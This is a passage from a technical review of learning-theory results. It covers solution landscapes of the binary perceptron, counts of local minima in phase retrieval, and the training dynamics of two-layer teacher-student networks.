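where *c* is a positive constant. The first term counts the ways to choose which weights to flip. The second is the cost of still satisfying every constraint after the flips. When *d* is small, √*d* is much larger than *d* ln(1/*d*), so the entropy is negative, which means that there are no solutions at that distance.

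Solutions are so far apart because every weight appears in every constraint. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights and 4,000 constraints, and the weighted sums of a solution are like independent positive draws from a bell curve. Flipping one weight then breaks each constraint with a probability of only about 0.6%, but the chance that all 4,000 still hold is about 8 × 10⁻¹². Almost certainly, none of the 10,000 possible flips gives another solution. By the same estimate, the nearest other solution is about a dozen flips away. This distance grows in proportion to *N*, so with ten million weights it would be more than 10,000 flips.

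Physicists compare this landscape to a golf course, where being close to the hole gives no hint that the hole is there. The landscape also has exponentially many local minima with a few errors left. These minima trap searches that change a few weights at a time, and they greatly outnumber the solutions. Huang and Kabashima concluded that learning time at any fixed density must grow exponentially with the number of weights.

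Existing algorithms seemed to contradict this. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four methods that find solutions up to densities between 0.69 and 0.75, in a time that grows almost linearly with the size of the problem. Two of them, SBPI and CP+R, process the training examples one at a time and make very simple updates to a limited set of discrete values. Either Huang and Kabashima had miscalculated how hard nearly all solutions are to find, or the algorithms were finding the rare exceptions.

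### Weighting solutions by their neighbors

Baldassi and colleagues started from solutions found by SBPI in a network with 1,001 weights and a density of 0.4, flipped one weight at a time, and kept only the flips that led to another solution. This random walk could move a distance proportional to *N*, which would be impossible from an isolated solution. In the teacher-student version, they used message passing to estimate the number of solutions near a chosen point. The estimates matched the theory of typical solutions around the teacher but were much higher around an SBPI solution. This suggests that the theory is correct for typical solutions and that SBPI finds atypical ones.

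To describe the solutions it does find, they changed the way solutions are weighted. Instead of counting every solution once, they studied the sum

$$\sum_{W} \mathcal{N}(W,d)^{\,y}$$

over all solutions *W*, where 𝒩(*W*, *d*) is the number of solutions at distance *d* from *W*. With *y* = 0, every solution has the same weight. As *y* grows, solutions with many neighbors count for more. For example, suppose there are e³⁰⁰ solutions with a single neighbor each and e¹⁰⁰ solutions with e⁵⁰ neighbors each. With equal weights, the crowded solutions are a fraction e⁻²⁰⁰ of the total. At *y* = 5 they have a combined weight of e³⁵⁰ and dominate the sum. Baldassi and colleagues raised *y* as far as the calculation allowed, to the point where the number of remaining reference solutions is no longer exponential in *N*.

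They found that at every constraint density below 0.833, there are solutions with positive local entropy at arbitrarily small distances. Close to these reference solutions, the local entropy is nearly the same as it would be without constraints. A dense region therefore has a core where the constraints rule out hardly any weight settings, on the scale the entropy measures. The core shrinks as the constraint density increases and vanishes at 0.833.

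Up to a density of about 0.77, the local entropy around the best reference solutions increases steadily with distance. Above that density, the replica symmetric calculation gives impossible results at some distances. Baldassi and colleagues speculated that below 0.77 the dense cores lie within one huge connected structure, which breaks into separate pieces above 0.77. Zecchina and Perrupato describe the further conjecture that learning becomes hard at this point even for clever algorithms. The best of the four heuristics stops finding solutions at about 0.75, which fits the conjecture. This is weak evidence, though, since a better heuristic might work at higher densities. In the teacher-student version, the density corresponding to 0.77 is about 1.1.

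For the teacher-student version, Baldassi and colleagues calculated that solutions at the center of dense regions also make fewer errors on new inputs than typical solutions do. The predicted error rate for these dense-region solutions closely matched that of SBPI solutions in networks with 10,001 weights. This is a prediction about the function a network learns, and it is fairly impressive because nobody designed SBPI to look for dense regions. But the researchers knew that the algorithms succeeded before they chose the new weighting, and the calculation does not explain why SBPI should end up in a dense region.

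The teacher's weights are random, so given only the training data, the teacher is equally likely to be any of the solutions. A solution's expected overlap with the teacher is therefore its average overlap with all solutions. A solution near the middle of the set has a higher average overlap than one picked at random, so it generalizes better. Consistent with this, Baldassi and colleagues found that the error falls further when the reference solution is chosen to have as many solutions as possible at a larger distance, and stops falling once those solutions are typical. The argument depends on the teacher being drawn at random from all weight settings. If real tasks corresponded to unusual teachers, solutions near the middle of the set might not generalize best.

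Local entropy can also guide a search. Baldassi and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo algorithm that favors higher local entropy instead of fewer errors. It found solutions up to a density of at least 0.65 in almost linear time. Ordinary simulated annealing, which reduces the number of errors while slowly lowering a temperature, takes exponentially long. Related ideas later led to methods for training deep networks that look for flat regions, and to calculations that give weight to connected paths of solutions instead of dense neighborhoods.

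### A rare cluster and an isolated majority

These results came from simulations and unproved replica calculations. The first part that mathematicians proved for the standard model was that a large connected cluster exists. In *Binary perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) defined a cluster as a set of solutions connected by single-weight flips, with every intermediate step also a solution in the set. They proved that, at low enough density, some cluster contains two solutions that differ in nearly all their weights.

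Abbe and colleagues also gave an algorithm that finds a solution in such a cluster in time proportional to *N*². It divides the weights into blocks and sets the first block arbitrarily. It then sets each weight in the next block to the sign that helps most of the constraints. For the block after that, it considers only the constraints with the lowest partial sums, and it repeats this with fewer and fewer constraints. To show that the solutions are connected, the researchers flipped a single weight in the first block, ran the algorithm again, and built a path between the two results. Repeating this gives a tree of connected solutions.

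Margins seem to matter for connectedness at higher densities too. Abbe and colleagues proved that nearly all solutions with a margin larger than the problem requires belong to clusters whose diameter is proportional to *N*. This fits Zecchina and Perrupato's picture, in which dense regions grow out of high-margin solutions surrounded by solutions with progressively lower margins.

Mathematicians still had to prove that typical solutions are isolated in the standard model. They had already done this for the symmetric binary perceptron, where the weighted sums must lie between −κ and κ. They fixed a solution first and then drew random data that it satisfies. It is easy to show that such a planted solution is isolated, but the conclusion carries over to ordinary random data only if the typical number of solutions is close to the average number. In the standard model, the typical number is exponentially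 smaller.

*Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, October 2026) proves that almost all solutions of the standard model are isolated, at every density and every margin. With high probability, all but a fraction e^(−*c*√*N*) of the solutions have no other solution within δ*N* flips, where *c* and δ are positive constants that depend on the density and the margin. Gong and Li call this property strong freezing. The result holds for any distribution of independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1.

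The proof starts from the expected fraction of solutions that have another solution nearby. This is at most a sum over pairs of nearby weight settings σ and τ. Each pair contributes the probability that both are solutions, multiplied by the average of 1/*Z* over the datasets for which they are, where *Z* is the total number of solutions. The sum is hard to estimate because *Z* depends on the same data that determine whether σ and τ are solutions.

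Gong and Li get around this by letting the number of constraints follow a Poisson distribution. Each constraint rules out some set of weight settings, and the numbers of constraints that rule out different sets are then independent. Suppose σ is a solution. Adding a constraint can remove τ but never restore it, and can only increase 1/*Z*. The standard FKG inequality therefore implies that the average of 1/*Z* times the indicator that τ survives is at most the product of their separate averages. With the two averaged separately, *Z* cancels in the sum over all pairs.

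The remaining step is similar to the rough estimate above. Two settings that differ in *k* weights have weighted sums that differ by about √*k* on a scale of √*N*, so a single constraint separates them with a probability of about √(*k*/*N*). Returning to a fixed number of constraints costs only a factor of 3√(α*N*), which gives

$$\text{expected fraction with a neighbor} \;\le\; 3\sqrt{\alpha N}\,\sum_{k=1}^{\delta N}\binom{N}{k}\,e^{-c'\sqrt{Nk}}$$

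for some constant *c′*. If δ is small, the exponential outweighs the number of ways to choose *k* weights, and the sum is tiny.

The theorem also implies that the solutions in Abbe and colleagues' large cluster are rare, because each has another solution one flip away. Abbe and colleagues had expected this for the standard model but had proved it only for the symmetric one.

### What stable and online algorithms can find

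An algorithm might still find isolated solutions, even though they look inaccessible. Researchers usually try to rule this out with the overlap gap property. A problem has this property if the overlap between two solutions never falls in a certain intermediate range, so any two solutions are either very similar or very different. A stable algorithm's output changes gradually as the data is gradually replaced. If its first and last outputs are very different, some output in between must have a forbidden overlap with the first. This argument requires the gap to hold between solutions to different but related datasets, as well as between solutions to a single dataset. That is hard to establish for isolated solutions, because isolation concerns only a single dataset.

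Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, found another way. They compare the data *G* with a slightly perturbed copy,

$$\tilde G = \sqrt{1-\eta}\,G + \sqrt{\eta}\,G'$$

where *G′* is a fresh dataset and η is tiny, though larger than (log *N*)/*N*. Their definition of a stable algorithm requires that, with high probability, its outputs on *G* and *G̃* differ in a vanishing fraction of the weights. (For outputs that are not exactly +1 or −1, they use ordinary distance.)

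They proved two theorems, which hold at every density and margin. First, a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most (3√17 − 9)/4, or about 0.84, when *N* is large. Second, if a stable algorithm finds some solution with probability approaching one, the probability that its solution is isolated approaches zero.

The figure of 0.84 comes from considering a stable algorithm that finds an isolated solution with probability *S*. Its outputs on the original and perturbed data will be close. Since an isolated solution has no other solutions near it, a small ball around the original output should contain exactly one solution to the perturbed problem with probability at least *S*. Gong and colleagues divide the weight settings in this ball into two parts, evenly enough that the probability of a solution in the first part times the probability of one in the second is at least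 2*S*²/9. This is possible because each isolated solution only barely satisfies at least one constraint, so after the perturbation no single candidate in the ball has much more than a one-half chance of being a solution.

If there were only ever one solution in the ball, finding one in the left part would make it less likely that the right part has one. In fact the opposite is true. The settings in the ball are all very similar, so data that favor one of them tend to favor the others. By a result called Pitt's inequality, both parts contain a solution with a probability of at least 2*S*²/9. That leaves at most 1 − 2*S*²/9 for the chance of exactly one solution, so

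$$\frac{2S^2}{9} \le 1 - S$$

which holds only if *S* is at most 0.84233.

The constant does not rule out a stable algorithm that finds isolated solutions 80% of the time and fails otherwise. But the theorem about reliable algorithms, together with strong freezing, shows that every reliable stable algorithm finds atypical solutions at any density where it works. Stable algorithms include Kim and Roche's 1998 majority algorithm, which inspired that of Abbe and colleagues, and any method whose output is a polynomial in the data of degree well below *N*/log *N*. Gong and colleagues expect that several newer algorithms are also stable, but have not proved it.

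*Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, November 2026) gives a stronger result for online algorithms. Here, online algorithms receive the inputs one entry at a time, whereas online methods in machine learning usually receive one training example at a time, as SBPI does. The algorithm sees the first entry of every input and has to choose the first weight, then sees the second entry of every input and has to choose the second weight, and so on. It can never change a weight once chosen, but it can otherwise do any amount of computation. Li and Schoenbach proved that the probability that such an algorithm outputs an isolated solution approaches zero as *N* grows, even if isolation only means having no other solution within slightly more than (log *N*)⁴ flips.

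Li and Schoenbach's proof concerns the last few weights. When only these remain, at most one choice of their signs can complete an isolated solution, because two such solutions would be too close together. The remaining entries are all random in the same way, so their order should not matter, and a successful algorithm has to choose the right sign for each one whenever it arrives. Li and Schoenbach deduce that, for a suitable number of last steps, the algorithm must in effect apply one fixed rule to all of them. But the resulting sums behave like draws from a bell curve. For the completion to be unique, these sums would have to satisfy every constraint, with at least one only just satisfied, and a fixed rule is very unlikely to achieve this.

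An equal-weight count of solutions correctly describes random solutions, but reliable stable algorithms almost never return solutions like these. The local-entropy calculation is a better guide to what the algorithms find, since it correctly describes the neighborhoods and error rates of SBPI solutions. The theorems support only part of it, showing that the algorithms avoid isolated solutions but not that they reach the densest regions or how they choose among the solutions there.

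### How many constraints algorithms can handle

Algorithms provably work only at densities far below the highest at which solutions exist. Kim and Roche proved that their algorithm works for densities below 0.005. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (Li, Schramm and Zhou, 2024) gave an algorithm that works up to 0.1. *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, August 2026) gave a formula for the highest density at which online algorithms can succeed, and proved that this density lies between 0.327 and 0.367.

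Jo and Lee follow the weighted sum of each constraint as the algorithm chooses the weights one by one. Without any steering, each sum would move like a random walk, and about half would end below zero. By choosing the sign of a weight, the algorithm can push the sums upward on average, but one sign has to serve all the constraints at once. As a result, the mean squared push per constraint is at most 2/(πα), if the whole process takes one unit of time. More constraints mean less push for each. If *E* is the smallest mean squared push that can keep every sum from ending below zero, the threshold is

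$$\alpha_{\text{online}} = \frac{2}{\pi E}$$

With the help of a computer, they proved that *E* lies between 1.736 and 1.944.

| Constraint density | What happens there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Highest density in Li, Schramm and Zhou's guarantee | Proof |
| 0.327 to 0.367 | Online algorithms stop working somewhere in this range | Proof by Jo and Lee |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | Four heuristic algorithms stop working | Simulations reported by Baldassi and colleagues |
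| About 0.77 | The dense regions may break apart | Replica calculation and conjecture |
| About 0.833 | Solutions disappear | Proof completed by Shmalo |

The online threshold is consistent with the higher figures. An online algorithm has to choose each weight before seeing the rest of the data, while the heuristics can revise their earlier choices. The limit at 0.327 to 0.367 therefore comes from missing information and is little evidence of where the dense regions break apart. No one has proved that they break apart at 0.77, or that efficient algorithms fail above it. Abbe and colleagues listed as an open problem whether the large cluster disappears at the same density where efficient algorithms stop working, and Gong and Li still describe it as open.

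A newer theory may help close the gap. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) studies Lipschitz algorithms, whose output can change at most in proportion to a change in the data. Its approach is closely related to the branching overlap gap property, which concerns trees of solutions instead of pairs. Li and Schoenbach expect the best algorithm of this kind to work at higher densities than Jo and Lee's, but no one has yet solved the equations numerically for the binary perceptron.

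### More layers, more weight values and more weights than needed

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to ordinary neural networks. Binary weights cannot change by small amounts, so none of these theorems is about SGD. With continuous weights, a solution that satisfies every constraint with some room to spare also cannot be completely isolated, because a small enough change to the weights violates none of them. At most, a looser version of the result might hold, in which training ends in unusually wide regions of the solution set.

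These results change little when weights can take a few more values. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) extended the local-entropy calculation to weights that can take several values but cannot change sign, as in biological synapses. Most solutions were still isolated, but rare dense regions still existed, and algorithms could reach them easily.

Baldassi and colleagues also adapted CP+R to train multilayer networks with binary weights on MNIST. The networks fit the whole training set and, with about ten million weights, misclassified as few as 1.25% of the test images. A random walk from the trained solution again led through a large connected cluster. Solutions reached later in the walk still fit the training data perfectly but did worse on test images than the starting point, so here too the algorithm had found a solution that was better than many of its neighbors.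 There is no calculation of typical solutions for MNIST to compare this experimental result with.

The closest theoretical link to large modern networks is a random-feature model that Zecchina and Perrupato review. The first of its two layers uses fixed random weights to turn an input with *D* entries into *N* features, and the second is a binary perceptron that learns from these features. A teacher generates the labels from the original input. Since *N* can be much larger than *D*, the model can have many more weights than it needs to fit the data.

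Suppose we keep the training data fixed and add features, each with its own weight. With too few weights, no solution exists. Above a size called the interpolation threshold, solutions appear, but typical ones are isolated and the rare dense clusters are disconnected from one another. None of the algorithms researchers tried could fit the data in this range. With still more features, the dense clusters merge into a large connected structure, and the algorithms start to succeed. In this model, extra weights make learning easier by connecting the rare good solutions. Even when the algorithms succeed, most solutions are still isolated and do poorly on new inputs.

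## Phase retrieval, where failed runs end in typical minima

In the binary perceptron, counting equally all the weight settings that fit the data wrongly predicts which ones algorithms find. A similar count of local minima that don't fit all the data describes very accurately where gradient training gets stuck in phase retrieval, a learning problem with continuous weights.

### Recovering a vector without the signs

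Many detectors record the intensity of a wave but not its phase, and phase retrieval is the task of reconstructing an object from intensities alone. In the simplified version that theorists study, the object is a hidden list of *d* numbers, θ\*, called the signal and scaled to length 1. Each measurement projects the signal onto a random vector *x* and reveals the size of the result but not its sign. If two projections are 1.3 and −0.4, for example, the data are 1.3 and 0.4. The vector −θ\* would give the same data, so no method can determine the signal's overall sign.

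The tutorial *Phase Retrieval* (2022) points out that this is equivalent to training a one-layer network that squares its output. It is also a teacher-student problem, with θ\* as the teacher's weights and the current guess θ as the student's. The student's output is correct on every new input if their overlap *q* is 1 or −1, and no better than a random vector's if *q* is 0.

Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, use the loss

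$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(y_i^2 - y_i^{*2})^2}{a + y_i^{*2}}, \qquad y_i = x_i\cdot\theta, \quad y_i^* = x_i\cdot\theta^*$$

where *n* is the number of measurements. The denominator turns the error into a relative one, so that a few very large measurements do not dominate. They set the constant *a* to 0.01 in most of their calculations.

The difficulty depends on the ratio α = *n*/*d*. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) lists the known limits. Below α = 0.5, no method beats guessing. Above α = 1, the data determine the signal, so the only solutions are θ\* and −θ\*, and every other minimum has a positive loss. A message-passing algorithm recovers the signal once α reaches 1.13, but gradient descent from a random start often ends in one of the positive-loss minima, even with several times that much data.

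### Counting the places where descent can stop

For a random function *f* of one variable, the Kac–Rice formula gives the average number of stationary points as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number}] = \int p_x(0)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,|f''(x)|\;\big|\;f'(x)=0\,\big]\,dx$$

Here *p_x*(0) is the probability density of a zero slope at *x*. The factor |*f″*| is needed because the slope stays close to zero over a wider interval around a gently curved stationary point than around a sharply curved one. As a check, we can take *f*(*x*) = *a* cos *x* + *b* sin *x* on a circle, with *a* and *b* drawn from a standard normal distribution. The density is 1/√(2π) and the average of |*f″*| is √(2/π), so the integrand is 1/π everywhere. Integrating over the circle gives 2, which matches the one peak and one trough of every such wave.

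With many weights, the gradient replaces the slope, and the absolute value of the Hessian's determinant replaces |*f″*|. Counting only the points with a given loss *e* and overlap *q* shows where the stationary points lie.

For phase retrieval, the calculation depends on the pairs (*y*, *y*\*) of predicted and true projections on the training data. Let ν be their joint distribution. The logarithm of the average number of stationary points, divided by *d*, is

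$$\Sigma(q,e) = \frac{1+\log\alpha}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\log(1-q^2) + \max_{\nu}\Big[-\frac{1}{2}\log\langle A\rangle_\nu + \kappa_\alpha(\nu) - \alpha H(\nu|\mu_q)\Big]$$

The term with *q* reflects how few points on the sphere have a large overlap with the signal. ⟨*A*⟩ is the mean squared slope of the individual examples' losses. The larger these slopes, the less likely they are to cancel. The term κ comes from the determinant. *H* is the relative entropy, which measures how unlikely the distribution ν is at a random point with overlap *q*, where the pairs would follow a two-dimensional bell curve. The maximum is over distributions with average loss *e* and no slope towards the signal. The maximizing distribution is also a prediction of what the network outputs on its training data at such points, and it determines the Hessian's spectrum.

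Maillard and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the number of local minima by counting stationary points where the loss curves downward in at most a vanishing fraction of directions and does not curve downward in the direction of the signal. They build on *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (Asgari, Montanari and Saeed, 2025), whose theorems use only the first condition; the second is new. Without it, the count at zero overlap would stay exponentially large for any amount of data.

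Because an average count can mislead in the same way as an average partition function, theorists distinguish two complexities:

$$\Sigma_{\text{annealed}} = \frac{1}{d}\log\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{N}], \qquad \Sigma_{\text{quenched}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}[\log\mathcal{N}]$$

The annealed complexity is always at least as large as the quenched complexity. If it is negative, minima of that kind almost certainly do not exist, because the probability of having at least one cannot exceed the average number. A positive value only suggests that typical datasets have such minima, since a few unusual datasets might contain nearly all of them. Ros, Ben Arous and colleagues combined the Kac–Rice formula with the replica method to get the quenched value in *Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models* (2018). *Typical number and stability of equilibria in large non-reciprocal complex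 systems* (2026) uses the same combination to separate typical features from those due to rare cases in systems without an energy function. Maillard and colleagues have only the annealed value for phase retrieval.

Sometimes counting minima is enough to predict where training ends, without knowing their basins of attraction. Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, proved that, for a broad class of losses and enough data per weight, all minima have the same large-scale properties, including the same error. They also ran gradient descent with 200 weights on a regression problem whose loss limits the influence of outliers, using 30 random starts for each dataset. Above a conjectured threshold in the amount of data, the runs almost always reached the same minimum. With less data, they ended far apart, so predicting where they end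 would require knowing which minima attract them.

### How a way down to the signal opens

Descent can succeed long before the bad minima disappear. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues showed why for the spiked matrix-tensor model in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (2019). In this model, the learner tries to recover a hidden vector from noisy measurements of the product of every pair of its entries and every group of *p* entries. The noise gives the loss the same random landscape as a mixed spherical spin glass. The hidden vector adds the terms −*m*²/(2Δ₂) − *m^p*/(*p*Δ_p), which lower the loss as the estimate's overlap *m* with the hidden vector grows, where Δ₂ and Δ_p are the noise variances for the pairs and the groups of *p*.

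At a stationary point with zero overlap, the Hessian is proportional to

$$W + t\,I - b\,vv^{T}$$

*W* is a random matrix whose eigenvalues form a semicircle from −2 to 2. The number *t* shifts the semicircle and is typically larger at points with lower loss. The last term lowers the curvature along the signal direction *v* by *b*, which grows as the noise in the pair products falls.

When *b* is at most 1, the last term does not visibly change the spectrum, and the smallest eigenvalue is *t* − 2. When *b* exceeds 1, one eigenvalue separates from the semicircle and moves to *t* − *b* − 1/*b*, and its eigenvector partly aligns with the signal. This is the BBP transition, named after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. Once the separated eigenvalue is negative, the former minimum is a saddle with a single downward direction, which leads towards the signal.

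Marginal minima, where *t* = 2, become unstable first as *b* increases. Their separated eigenvalue is −(*b* − 1)²/*b*, which is negative as soon as it leaves the semicircle. A slightly lower minimum with *t* = 2.02 remains stable until *b* is about 1.15. Gradient flow from a random start approaches marginal minima, so it should begin to succeed at *b* = 1. For *p* = 3 and Δ₃ = 1, this threshold is 1/Δ₂ = 2. In numerical solutions of the equations for infinite size, the loss levelled off permanently when 1/Δ₂ was 1.5 or 1.9. At 2.3 and 2.7, it stayed near a similar plateau for a while and then fell to the global minimum.

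At 2.3 there were still exponentially many bad minima with lower loss than the plateau. They did not hinder training, because a random start almost never lies in their basins of attraction.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derived the same threshold without counting minima. They took the equations for the correlation and response functions of a spherical spin glass and added one for the overlap with the signal. A tiny overlap grows or shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to *b* − 1. The derivation is not rigorous, but the threshold agrees with earlier numerical estimates.

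The value of *b* is the same for all minima at zero overlap, so knowing that the flow ends at marginal minima is enough to predict the outcome. In phase retrieval, marginal minima with different losses become unstable at different values of α, so predicting the outcome also requires knowing which of them trap the flow.

### A way down that closes during the run

In phase retrieval, a downhill direction towards the signal can exist at the start of training and then disappear. The second derivative of a single example's loss with respect to the prediction *y* is (12*y*² − 4*y*\*²)/(*a* + *y*\*²), which is negative when the prediction is less than about 58% of the true size. At a random start, the predictions are unrelated to the true values, so the student's predictions for many of the largest measurements are far too small. These examples curve the loss downward along their own vectors *x*,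 which lean towards the signal or its opposite because their projections onto it are large. As descent fits the training data, these second derivatives become positive and the downhill direction disappears.

*From Zero to Hero* (Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota, 2024) calculates when this happens for the loss with *a* = 1. Above α = 1.13, a random start has a downward direction correlated with the signal. The minima where descent gets stuck have such a direction only above about α = 6.55. Between these values, in an infinitely large system, the direction disappears before descent can use it. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) also examines how separated eigenvalues in neural networks depend on training time.

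Finite systems often escape in time because the overlap with the signal starts at around 1/√*d* and grows exponentially. With 512 weights, it has to grow about twentyfold to become large. With a million weights, it has to grow about a thousandfold, but this takes only a little more than twice as long. Simulations of any practical size therefore succeed with much less data than infinite-size theory requires. Starting the student along the initial downward direction instead of at random uses this effect, and Bonnaire and colleagues found that such runs succeed from α = 2.14.

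Testing the infinite-size theory required removing the early escape. The runs held the overlap at zero while the loss fell, and only then switched to ordinary gradient descent. With this start, they began to succeed at about α = 5.5, closer to the predicted 6.55. Holding the overlap at zero requires knowing the signal, so this could not serve as a training method.

### Predicted and observed minima

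Maillard and colleagues used the same method with 512 weights and also held the overlap at values above zero. They kept it fixed for 60,000 steps before releasing it. They ran each combination of α and starting overlap 1,000 to 2,400 times, with new data each time. A run counted as a success if the absolute value of its final overlap was above 0.99.

In the theory, the minima at each overlap have losses within a band, and the most numerous, or typical, minima have one loss within it. At overlaps of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the failed runs had average losses inside this band and close to that of typical minima. At zero overlap, with α at 3.5 and 4.5, the researchers also compared the Hessian's eigenvalues, the second derivatives of the individual losses, and the joint distribution of predicted and true projections with the predictions for typical minima. All three matched, even in the tails, except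 for a sharp peak in the second derivatives that the simulations did not resolve.

The match in the projections is the most impressive part because their distribution is far from a bell curve. At a bad minimum with zero overlap, the student's outputs on the training data are close to the true sizes, yet the student has learned nothing about the signal and would do no better than chance on new inputs. So the theory describes both the loss and how the student fits the training data without generalizing. However, it does not fully predict the final overlap. For these comparisons, Maillard and colleagues kept only the minima whose overlap was within 0.05 of the chosen value.

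They then calculated when the minima become unstable, meaning that a downhill direction toward the signal appears. At zero overlap, this happens at α = 2.76 for the minima with the highest loss and at 4.39 for those with the lowest. The runs' success rate passed one half near the threshold calculated for typical minima, and Bonnaire and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same loss gave a transition at about 4.0. Both results support the idea that typical minima trap the runs.

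The Kac–Rice count reaches zero only at α = 7.49. It does not detect the instability because a single separated eigenvalue does not change the overall distribution of eigenvalues. From α = 4.39 on, all the points in the count should be saddles, so the range in which descent succeeds despite true bad minima is probably quite narrow for this loss, and the gap between 4.0 and 7.49 overstates it.

The agreement is weaker in other cases. For *a* = 1, the theory predicts a transition at 5.94, while the runs had a gradual one between 4.15 and 5.20. For *a* = 0.01 and larger starting overlaps, runs succeeded with clearly less data than predicted. This is partly because failed runs drifted to higher overlaps before getting stuck, but a gap remained after Maillard and colleagues corrected for the drift. They suspect the remaining gap comes from finite-size effects and the use of annealed counts, since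 a quenched calculation should lower the predicted threshold.

Because of the drift, "typical" here can only mean typical among minima with the same overlap and loss. In the annealed calculation, the most numerous minima have zero overlap, so a run that starts with some overlap and fails at a higher one has moved away from them. With only 512 weights, deviations from typicality as small as the one in the (3+4) spin glass could also go undetected.

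### Why the perceptron looks different

Comparing phase retrieval with the binary perceptron, where algorithms find atypical solutions, sets failed runs against successful ones. A successful phase retrieval run ends at θ\* or −θ\*, two points among what may be exponentially many minima, and a count of typical minima doesn't describe them. A fair comparison requires knowing whether failed perceptron searches end in typical local minima with a few errors left. If they do, the two problems are more alike than they seem.

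Part of the difference may come from counting local minima in one case and only exact solutions in the other. Descent can stop at any local minimum, whatever its loss, so a count of exact solutions leaves out the places where an algorithm might stop earlier. This does not explain why descent should favor the most numerous minima, which Maillard and colleagues adopt as a working hypothesis. The hypothesis would follow if the size of a minimum's basin of attraction did not depend on its loss, but whether that is true is an open question.

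Another conjecture is that descent ends in typical minima because they are marginally stable, and that their number plays no direct role. The typical minima in phase retrieval are marginal, as are the minima where gradient flow stops in spherical spin glasses. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because descent in mixed spin glasses ends at marginal minima that are not the most numerous.

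Continuous weights probably matter too. When the data change slightly, a minimum with positive curvature in every direction moves slightly and survives. An isolated solution of the binary perceptron cannot move, so it either survives unchanged or disappears, and Gong and colleagues' proof about stable algorithms depends on this fragility. Their proof therefore does not carry over directly to phase retrieval. This explanation for the different results is unproved, and it is weakest for marginal minima, which a small change in the data can move far along their flattest directions.

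Above α = 1, phase retrieval has only one solution, up to its sign, so we cannot use it to study which solution training selects when many fit the data. That requires a model with continuous weights and many exact solutions.

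## Two-layer networks whose training can be calculated

Two-layer networks have continuous weights, and large ones can fit the same data in many ways. For some two-layer networks, physicists can calculate the course of training instead of counting minima and guessing which ones training reaches. The approach dates from the 1990s. It relies on a simplification that holds for random inputs, where a network's average error depends on its weights only through a few overlaps.

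### From thousands of weights to a few overlaps

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied a student network with *K* hidden units that learns from a teacher with *M* hidden units. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the *N* inputs and passes it through a smooth S-shaped function *g*. The network's output is the sum over its hidden units:

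$$\text{student}(\xi) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} g(J_i\cdot\xi), \qquad \text{teacher}(\xi) = \sum_{n=1}^{M} g(B_n\cdot\xi)$$

Here ξ is the input, and *J* and *B* are the weight vectors of the hidden units. The student trains on one random example at a time, taking a single gradient step on each and never reusing it.

If the entries of the input are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the weighted sums follow a joint bell curve when *N* is large. Its correlations are the overlaps

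$$R_{in} = J_i\cdot B_n, \qquad Q_{ik} = J_i\cdot J_k$$

together with the teacher's own overlaps, which never change. These overlaps determine the average error. With 1,000 inputs and three hidden units in each network, the student has 3,000 weights, but only 15 numbers matter: nine values of *R* and six of *Q*.

Each training step changes the overlaps slightly, and over many examples the random parts of these changes average out. If *t* is the number of examples divided by *N*, the overlaps follow

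$$\frac{dR_{in}}{dt} = \eta\langle\delta_i y_n\rangle, \qquad \frac{dQ_{ik}}{dt} = \eta\langle\delta_i x_k\rangle + \eta\langle\delta_k x_i\rangle + \eta^2\langle\delta_i\delta_k\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and *x* and *y* are the weighted sums in the student and the teacher. The factor δ*ᵢ* is the student's error on the current example multiplied by the slope of *g* at *xᵢ*. The angle brackets stand for averages over inputs, which Saad and Solla could work out exactly for their choice of *g*. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, later proved that the equations become exact for large inputs. Over any fixed span of *t*, the overlaps in an actual run differ from the solution by an amount of order 1/√*N*.

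### The plateau and specialization

Saad and Solla solved the equations for three student units and three teacher units, with the teacher's weight vectors perpendicular and of length 1. The error fell quickly at first and then stayed almost constant for a long time. On this plateau, all the student units have the same overlap with every teacher unit. For *K* = *M* and a small learning rate, the overlap and the error are

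$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K(2K-1)}}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{K}{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{6} - K\arcsin\frac{1}{2K}\right]$$

With three units, the student's error falls to 0.0203 before its units begin to differ. That is 96% lower than the error of 0.5 for a student that always outputs zero.

The plateau is unstable because training strengthens any slight tendency of a student unit to be more similar to one teacher unit than to the others. At a learning rate of 0.1, Saad and Solla's formula implies that such differences grow by a factor of *e* whenever *t* increases by about 217. The initial differences in their calculation were at most 10⁻¹², so they take roughly 28 of these periods to become large. A random start with 1,000 inputs has differences of around 0.03 and needs only three or four periods. The student units then specialize, each becoming similar to a different teacher unit, and the error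 falls to zero. Which student unit matches which teacher unit depends on small chance differences in the starting weights, but the network computes the same function either way.

Unlike the average error, the overlaps also make it possible to predict which unusual inputs will cause large errors. For example, when the teacher's three weighted sums are 3, 0 and 0, the teacher and a specialized student both output about 1.00, but a student on the plateau outputs about 1.68. Its error on this input is 0.24, more than ten times its average error.

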